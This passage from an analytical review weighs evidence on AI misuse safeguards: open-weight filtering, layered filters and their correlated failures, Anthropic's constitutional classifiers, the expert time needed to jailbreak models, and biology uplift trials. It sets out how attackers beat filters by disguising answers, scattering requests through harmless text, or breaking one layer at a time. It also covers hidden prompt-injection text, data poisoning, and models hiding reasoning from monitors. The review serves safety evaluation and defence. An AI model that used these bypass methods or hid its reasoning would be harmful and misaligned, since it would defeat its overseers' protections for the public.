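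The main doubt about the study is whether its results apply to leading models. Its models were small, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. They were also weak for their size, since the team stopped training them once they scored 50% on the original biology test, barely above the 46% achieved by always choosing the longest answer. There was much less dangerous knowledge to keep out than in a leading model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because its filter, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, became more effective as models got larger.

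In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. The tenfold figure matches the result of *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper, a joint first author of that study, is also in the report's writing group. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but the figure is best treated as one team's result on small models.

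Companies have adopted filtering anyway. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, lists it as one of two current kinds of safeguard within the model, alongside training after the main stage. OpenAI used some of the proposed techniques in gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight model since 2019. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company also fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is the right kind of test for an open model because it measures how capable a version an attacker could end up with. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and outsiders may find stronger attacks.

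The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and reduced this ability before releasing the weights. The model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so more training could probably reverse the reduction.

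None of these remedies has changed the overall judgement much. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature", and the 2026 report says there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard them.

### The case for openness

Open weights also have large benefits, including some for safety. Outsiders can study an open model's internals, retrain it and publish what they find. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so other researchers could do this. Companies usually give outsiders much less access to closed models, which makes those models harder to test properly.

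Most people who want to work on advanced AI can't afford to train it. The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives an estimate of $191 million for the cost of the computing power for Google's Gemini alone. With open weights, speakers of a minority language can adapt a model someone else paid for, and a hospital can run one on its own computers so patients' records never leave the building.

Openness also lowers prices. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes very large cost reductions once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks. Releasing a model's weights may also benefit its developer. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing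 the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American firms.

Krywko also quotes an opponent, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who thinks a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has as much commercial stake in this argument as Moonshot does. Bengio and his co-authors expected open weights to increase competition among firms that build applications, but were unsure about the effect on firms that train the leading models.

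In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing an open-weight model may outweigh the added risk when the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. For open-weight models generally, they write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and that the tests should account for attackers removing the safeguards. This is unusually direct for a report that avoids policy recommendations.

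### How far open models trail closed ones

Safeguards on a closed model matter most while no open model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

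Other estimates vary. The 2026 report put the gap at less than a year. The research group Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the gap shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months more recently. A single release can change the gap quickly. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, only a month after the peak of almost ten months.

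The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth, and three months may be too low.

Suppose a closed model with perfect safeguards gains a dangerous skill today. If an open model with the same skill comes out in three months, and people can remove its safeguards, the closed model's safeguards will have delayed access to the skill by only three months. That delay can still be valuable, for instance to a software company that needs to fix a flaw before attackers find it. Because closed models keep improving, their safeguards always limit access to the newest few months of progress.

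The delay could be longer than the benchmark gap, because an open model may match a closed one on average and still lack a particular dangerous skill, especially if its developer filtered the training data well. Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent machines in a data centre, where the owner might notice what they were doing.

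Open models can still be harmful despite these obstacles. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Even with a ten-month lag behind closed models, the open models of December 2026 have passed the general ability that closed models had in mid-2025. The extra safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced around that time therefore no longer keep that level of general ability out of reach. Whether today's open models would give dangerous help with biology depends partly on what their developers filtered out of the training data, which outsiders have little way of knowing. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what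 they removed or how well it worked.

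## Filters, monitoring and layered defences

A company that runs a model on its own servers can intercept every message before it reaches the model and every answer before it reaches the user, so it can add safeguards outside the model. Attackers can't remove these safeguards, and the company can change them at any time. Much of the progress against jailbreaks since the 2025 report has come from them, though only some companies have invested heavily in them, and mostly to prevent one kind of misuse.

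### The safeguards around a hosted model

An input filter checks the user's message and an output filter checks the answer, and each can catch things the other can't. A question about swimming-pool chemicals may look harmless, so only an output filter could detect that the answer goes on to discuss poison gas. An output filter may classify an answer in a private code as nonsense if it doesn't also have the question.

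A company can also monitor what happens inside the model as it writes. A common tool is a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside the network into a score for how harmful the conversation is. The model has already computed those numbers, so a probe adds almost no computation. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that text too. In the *Second Key Update*, Clare and colleagues warn that if developers use what the monitor finds to train the model, the model may learn to leave suspicious steps out of its reasoning and still produce the harmful result.

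Other safeguards target the user rather than the message. A company can ask for identification, reserve risky features for approved customers or close an account. GovAI lists access control and monitoring as the two current kinds of safeguard at the level of the deployed product. Anthropic restricted access strictly in April 2026, offering its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations.

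Human reviewers can check what the filters flag. The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that human oversight can be essential where a system might do something unacceptable, but that it isn't practical for a chat service with millions of users. Reviewers also tend to trust the automated system more than they should.

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and its filters flag 0.05% of them, or 5,000. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 417 hours, a day's work for 52 people. If only ten of the 10 million conversations are dangerous and the filters flag all ten, then 499 out of every 500 flagged conversations are innocent, and reviewers would be tempted to approve conversations without checking them.

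A company can also use rapid response to repair its filters after someone finds a way past them. The 2025 report gives this method a success rate of more than 95%, a figure that almost certainly comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's method, a language model writes many variations on a newly discovered jailbreak, and the developer trains a filter on them. This substantially reduced the success of the kinds of attack the filter was trained on, and of some other kinds, while only modestly increasing refusals of harmless requests.

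The citation has no asterisk, although two of its five authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, also supervised Anthropic's work on filters. The result comes from a benchmark, where the researchers already knew which messages were attacks. Outside a benchmark, someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to use it for a crime has good reason to keep it secret. Companies try to counter this by paying people who report jailbreaks, but that works only if an honest person finds the same jailbreak.

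### The report's two-sided judgement

Section 3.4.2 of the 2025 report, on monitoring and intervention, says that several layers of safeguards protect better than one, but that "moderately skilled users can often circumvent these safeguards". It also says that layers bring delays, costs and privacy concerns.

The section has good evidence that simple edits can remove watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or pictures. It has much less evidence that people can get past filters that block dangerous requests. The International AI Safety Report 2025 lists how easily people can circumvent monitoring as one of the main gaps in the evidence, and adds that scientists lack a thorough quantitative understanding of how well these methods work in real-world settings. If nobody has measured how easily people get past the filters, it is hard to know that moderately skilled users often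 do, as the report claims.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 is more convincing when it describes many of these methods as simple and effective in typical use. A typical user isn't trying to get past the safeguards, and a filter that stops careless or half-hearted requests is useful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses was limited, and that developers varied widely in how much they disclosed.

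### How much three layers are worth

Defence in depth means layering imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where every slice has holes but nothing gets through unless the holes line up.

Suppose that a company has an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, and that each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others. The share of requests that gets past all three is

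0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But wording that fools one safeguard may well fool the next. Suppose instead that whatever gets past the input filter also gets past each of the other two half the time. Then the share is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 10 get through if the layers fail independently and 250 if their failures are linked in this way. The linked layers are still worth having, since a single layer would let through 1,000. But a company that tested each layer separately and multiplied the failure rates would underestimate its failures by a factor of 25.

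The evidence suggests that when layers work in similar ways, their failures are linked. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as managing files and databases. An AI "judge" decides whether to allow each action before the agent takes it. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. About half of what got past one judge also got past the other, the same proportion as in the 2.5% example.

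Yang got a very different result from an AI judge paired with fixed rules that block any action whose text matches certain patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both. That is close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent, so a pattern-matcher and a language model seem to make different mistakes.

Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would do the same job:

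*n* = ln(share missed by every layer) ÷ ln(share missed by a typical layer).

For the two judges, *n* is about 1.3, so adding the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. The three linked layers in the example above are worth

ln(0.025) ÷ ln(0.10) ≈ 1.6

independent layers.

A layer's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Under stricter scoring, adding cloud-computing rules to a rule list cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but caught two or three that each stack of judges had missed.

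However, nobody in Yang's study was trying to bypass the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and the near-independence of rules and judges would then provide very little protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around small open-weight models and let automated attacks adapt to each one. On their main test model, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. Five safeguards made no clear difference, and another lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate AI model that checks both requests and answers, lowered it to 3%. A different kind of attack got past the same safeguard 19% of the time, even with a thirtieth of the search effort. The 10% in the layer calculation therefore depends on who is attacking.

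Alotaibi and Ahmed's study also suggests why different safeguards fail on the same requests. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and these tended to get through whichever safeguard was used. The same was true when they ran one attack twice with no safeguard. Accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the overlap in failures among the six weaker safeguards. A company may therefore gain more from finding out which requests get through easily than from buying another filter.

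More layers also mean more wrongful refusals, because any one layer can block a harmless request. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they block

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a far more extreme case, in which their full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts. They would have expected 60% from tests of single layers.

Attackers also gain an advantage if they can tell which layer stopped them, because they can then work on one layer at a time, and the effort of beating the layers adds up instead of multiplying. Similarly, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite 2026 work by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Clare and colleagues also report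 that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several layers together. A company can make this harder by giving the same refusal message whichever layer blocked the request.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the most thoroughly documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described them in January 2025, too late for the 2025 report to take them into account.

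The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them in the form of known jailbreaks, and trains an input filter and an output filter on the results. The output filter updates its score with every token and can stop an answer mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

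Sharma and colleagues report results for two versions. One was a prototype, which they invited 405 people to attack, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No single jailbreak got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which would have made it useless as a product.

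An improved version, for chemical weapons only, was far more practical. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unfiltered model's, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, and it needed 23.7% more computing power. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. However, the paid attackers never targeted this version. They spent their thousands of hours testing the earlier filter, which was too impractical to sell.

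Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer of the prototype added, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. The refusals, the only layer inside the model, therefore contributed very little. Adding the input filter cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%.

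A programming error in the prototype caused what seemed to be a universal jailbreak. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Calculations based on the filters' accuracy would not have accounted for this error.

Attackers broke a later version of the two-filter design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The output filter checked answers without the question, so attackers could disguise an answer so that only someone who also had the question could understand it. Other attacks scattered a request through harmless text to get it past the input filter.

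Anthropic responded with a filter that checks the question and the answer together. It worked better but used 50% more computing power, so Anthropic then built more efficient systems in which a small filter checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the newest system, the small filter is a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues report for each design. A "serious break" is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got useful answers to all eight.

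| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost of filters | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

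The reduction in computing power is the most convincing result. The newest system needs about a thirtieth as much as the separate filters, which removes a good excuse for not using such a system. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier study, but the table shows a much smaller improvement over their own version of the separate filters.

It is less clear that the newest system is harder to break than the one before it. The previous system had five serious breaks in 569,000 attempts. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.74 serious breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be

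*e*^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48.

So even if the newest system were no better, it would do this well about half the time. The 1,736 hours spent attacking it are good evidence that it is hard to break, but not that it is harder to break than before. The zeros in the table also cover only Anthropic's reward programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a large filter, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

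Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguise what the user and the model are discussing. Each question has four options, so 32.3% is not much better than guessing. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

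Adding the probe seems to help more than adding another ordinary filter would. The errors of the probe and the larger filter overlapped less than those of two ordinary filters, which fits Yang's finding about dissimilar layers. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this on saved attacks, which couldn't adapt to the probe. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a different probe, it caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of those that an attack had reworked.

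### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best outside evidence on how much effort it takes to circumvent safeguards comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the older system to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer system, a roughly fortyfold increase.

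The experts succeeded both times. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Davies (2025), a member of the testing team, mentions in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team worked with Anthropic on constitutional classifiers, finding attacks and helping to fix them.

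The fortyfold figure partly compares two different tasks. Finding and applying an attack that was already public took 10 minutes, while inventing a new one took seven hours. An expert would presumably have needed longer than 10 minutes to break the older system from scratch. The difference still matters in practice, because blocking the public attacks stops people who can only copy them, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

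Two systems are also too few to establish a trend for the whole industry, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The results vary enormously:

- One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects.
- For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.
- Open-weight models took far less time than well-defended closed ones.

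The institute attributes most of this variation to how much effort companies spend on defences, rather than to how capable their models are. In data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A smarter model may even be harder to protect, because it can follow a conversation in a language or code that a smaller filter doesn't understand.

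In November 2025, Clare and colleagues reported in their list of highlights that sophisticated attackers can still get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. That is much more often than the filter results above would suggest, but the figure comes from developers' reports on prompt injection, which usually means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling an AI shopping assistant to reveal the customer's address. The victim is usually the user, and the attack doesn't need the model to explain anything dangerous, so the figure can't show how easily someone could get help with a weapon.

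Clare and colleagues also cite evidence that safeguards are becoming cheaper to beat relative to the cost of building them. Their main example is that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to make it misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. This is worrying for developers, but someone using a chat window has no access to the training data. The institute's times are more relevant to that person, and for biology they suggest that safeguards are becoming harder to beat.

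### Whether "low to moderate effort" still fits

The 2025 report's phrase "low to moderate effort" described models with adversarial training, so results for products with filters can't prove it wrong. But most readers will have taken the phrase to describe the chatbots they use.

The effort needed to break the best-defended systems for biological misuse is no longer "low", but "moderate" is harder to rule out. Breaking them took experts most of a working day or, in Anthropic's programme, usually more than 24 hours of work. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, which is no obstacle to a government or a well-funded group. A beginner would face a much larger obstacle, provided that nobody had published a working attack. These times come from models released before November 2025, so they don't show how long it would take to break a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

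The phrase still describes much of the rest of the industry. With some companies' models, an expert needed half an hour to get around the safeguards, even for biology. The UK AI Security Institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, and that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

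## Biological and chemical capability

Circumventing a chatbot's safeguards gains an attacker nothing if the chatbot can provide no more information about dangerous biology than a search engine can. The International AI Safety Report 2025 concludes in section 2.1.4 that general-purpose AI lowers some barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but that its effect in the real world "remains unclear".

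The evidence comes from four kinds of test, which can be illustrated by asking whether a chatbot helps people bake bread. In a knowledge test, the chatbot answers questions about baking. In a plan rating, professional bakers compare its recipes with recipes by other bakers. In an uplift study, beginners write recipes with or without the chatbot, and judges compare the results. In a hands-on trial, both groups bake the bread.

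A high score on a knowledge test doesn't show that a beginner could get the same answers out of the model, or would know what to do with them. When experts rate a plan, they are judging something nobody has tried. A paper-based uplift study measures how much a model helps a person with written tasks, but doing well on these doesn't show that the person could do the lab work. A hands-on trial comes closest to real conditions, although the organisers usually provide the lab and materials. Such trials are also slow and expensive, so there have been very few.

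The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that studying real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks as stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and someone has to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. A company that wants to measure the most its model could reveal turns them off, so the result shows what an attacker could get after bypassing them completely. If the safeguards stay on, a low score could mean that the model knows little or only that it refused to answer.

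### What OpenAI found with o1

Results from before o1 were fairly reassuring. The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites studies of several earlier models, in which plans made with AI were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. In one, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The research organisation RAND also found little difference, but its participants used public models that refused some of their requests, so its result partly reflects the safeguards and is weaker evidence of what the models knew.

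Biological and chemical capability rose sharply with o1 in September 2024. The 2025 report gives three results, all from OpenAI's own tests. Experts rated o1's plans above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. On a set of questions about the final stage of a biological attack, o1 scored 80%, up from 15% for GPT-4o.

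The first two are plan ratings, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains the method. Forty-six biology experts made thousands of comparisons between a model's answer and one from a human expert with internet access. OpenAI picked each human answer at random from the three best and matched the formatting. The answers from o1 won 75% of the time on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding, and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure. These figures differ slightly from those in the 2025 report, presumably because the report's came from an earlier card. The December card came out on the report's cutoff date for evidence.

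The 80% for laboratory instructions seems to be the rating for ease. If so, it records how easy a procedure looked to an expert reading it, and nobody tested the procedure in a laboratory. A procedure can look easy because it leaves something out, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that o1's instructions omitted crucial safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment.

The jump from 15% to 80% comes from a knowledge test, and OpenAI used another of its own models, o1-preview, to mark the answers. The company checked the marking against one biosecurity expert's judgement. It didn't publish the questions, for good reason, so outsiders can't tell how well they capture the practical difficulties. The International AI Safety Report 2025 makes the same point.

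OpenAI got these results from a version of o1 without the safety training the public version received. It gave no overall win rates for the public version, because that version consistently refused to help with some stages. The figures therefore describe what someone might gain by circumventing o1's safeguards. The publicised jailbreak for o1 may not have produced answers this good, although the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of other models reduced their accuracy only slightly.

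OpenAI's card also includes tests in which human experts did better:

- On questions about fixing mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists.
- On a similar public test, o1 scored 33–34%, against an expert average of 38.4%.
- On multiple-choice questions about hands-on know-how, o1 beat the median expert's 57% but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

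The summary box in section 2.1.4 includes the finding that models surpassed expert-written plans but omits these weaker results. Someone who read only the box would overestimate o1's lead over experts.

### From "low" to "medium"

At the time, OpenAI rated the danger of its models as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only those rated medium or below. It rated GPT-4o low for chemical and biological threats. It rated o1 medium because the model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat.

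The change therefore concerned experts. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because experts already know a great deal, but it thought the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do. It also kept the medium rating for the public version, which had safeguards, as a precaution.

OpenAI was surprisingly definite that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", reasoning that they can't replace hands-on laboratory skills. But Bengio and the other writers point out that the company hadn't tested how useful o1 was to novices. OpenAI may well have been right, but its conclusion depended on an untested assumption about laboratory work.

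The closest thing to an uplift study in the card involved six biology experts, who used o1 for a week while answering questions about biological threats. All six found it more useful than the internet alone, and two said it was significantly helpful for information they wouldn't have found online. The 2025 report mentions "details that expert evaluators could not find online" but doesn't give the number of evaluators.

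There was also no published trial of novices doing laboratory work with a chatbot's help, and governments keep much of what they know about real attackers classified. Studies also defined "novice" differently. Some used it for any member of the public and others for someone with a bachelor's degree in the subject, though a model that helps a biology graduate may not help someone without that training.

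### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, a better knowledge test introduced in 2025 by SecureBio and others, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require images. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts who took the test, each of whom answered questions within their own speciality.

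The 94% is a ranking among people, and o3 didn't get 94% of the questions right. Scores on this test are low for everyone, and the experts averaged only about 22%. Each question lists several statements, and the answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting the whole question right is

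0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22.

Someone who judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would score about 44%, so a moderate advantage in knowledge can double the score. OpenAI's card reports that o1 scored 59% on virology questions from SecureBio, but in an easier format with one correct answer per question, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it considered the test saturated, because even the company's previous model had beaten the expert average. Once every leading model passes, the test can't show which of them would be more dangerous if misused.

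### Trials with people

Three trials measured how much AI models from around mid-2025 helped people. Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. These participants used several companies' models with the safeguards on. The third trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that model the steps of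 making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The companies' safety filters were off.

The table gives some of the results. The figures are average scores for the written plan, the share of questions answered correctly for the two tests, and the share of people who succeeded for the laboratory tasks.

| Task | People | Safeguards | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
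| Written weapons plan | 8–10 per group | Removed | 25% | 63% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 10 | On | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 | On | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 153 | Filters off | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completing all core laboratory tasks | 153 | Filters off | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI helped novices a lot on written questions. On both question sets in the table, novices with AI beat the average for experts who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate overall with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

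Part of the gain may come from the AI helping participants find the right source, because it made no clear difference on one long virology task where every participant received the key research paper at the start. The participants were also unusual novices, since some in the study had experience testing or prompting AI models. Only ten people answered the written questions, and none of them had a science background.

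Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a model with excellent safeguards might still answer most of it. The result does suggest that an attacker could get a good deal of useful background knowledge without any jailbreak.

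In the laboratory trial, by contrast, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

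After the trial, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could reduce the chance of success or more than double it. People with AI were ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which suggests a modest benefit.

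The AI models were good at step-by-step instructions but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices would struggle to notice such mistakes. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and participants with and without AI both rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

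These results don't show that the written tests were wrong. On many of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, the AI models did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Someone with more practice might get more, but would still have to do the laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, only 60% of the AI group ever uploaded photographs for the model to look at.

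### Safeguards added before the evidence was in

Three AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, before any of the laboratory results were available.

Anthropic was first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company hadn't determined whether the model needed these protections. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of stricter rules for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added filters against long, detailed help with such weapons, but didn't try to block every isolated fact. It said it might relax the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

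The planning trial shows how close the decision was. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. By Anthropic's own analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, so the model was under the line. But the groups were tiny and the scores varied widely. With a control score of 25%, the line is at

2.8 × 25% = 70%,

just seven points above the 63% that participants with the model averaged. Anthropic judged this too close to rule out a serious risk.

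Anthropic also set a second threshold, an uplift of five times or a gain of 80 percentage points, above which it expected significant additional risk. No participant in this trial could have crossed it, because if the control group scores 25%, a perfect plan is only four times as good and 75 points higher. The trial could therefore show that a model was probably safe enough, or be inconclusive, but it could not show that the model was dangerous by this standard.

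The other tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. On one long virology task, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign that the stricter rules were needed. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, which was short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than the previous model. Every participant in the planning trial, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake.

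OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said in June that the company expected its coming models to reach its "High" level, which by then meant that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI hadn't tested o1 with this group. The company admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons, but thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding on safeguards. It later treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that they were.

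In June, OpenAI still placed o3 below the High level, even though the model had outperformed 94% of the experts on the virology test. The company evidently didn't think a high score on a knowledge test was enough to show that a model would help novices.

Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered what the company calls an early warning alert. This decision differed slightly from the other two because Google DeepMind found that the model's technical knowledge alone was enough to count as a warning sign.

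Saying that a dangerous capability could not be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it was found, and it depends on the quality of the test. A trial with 20 people can rule out very little, so a company that runs small trials and takes its own rules seriously will add safeguards to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. This uses some extra computing and inconveniences some biologists, but it seems better than leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. In the first Key Update, published in October 2025 after all three decisions, Bengio still called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested".

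### Skill, materials and the speed of progress

Few people now dispute that AI models contain a lot of biological knowledge, but people disagree about how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from a lack of knowledge.

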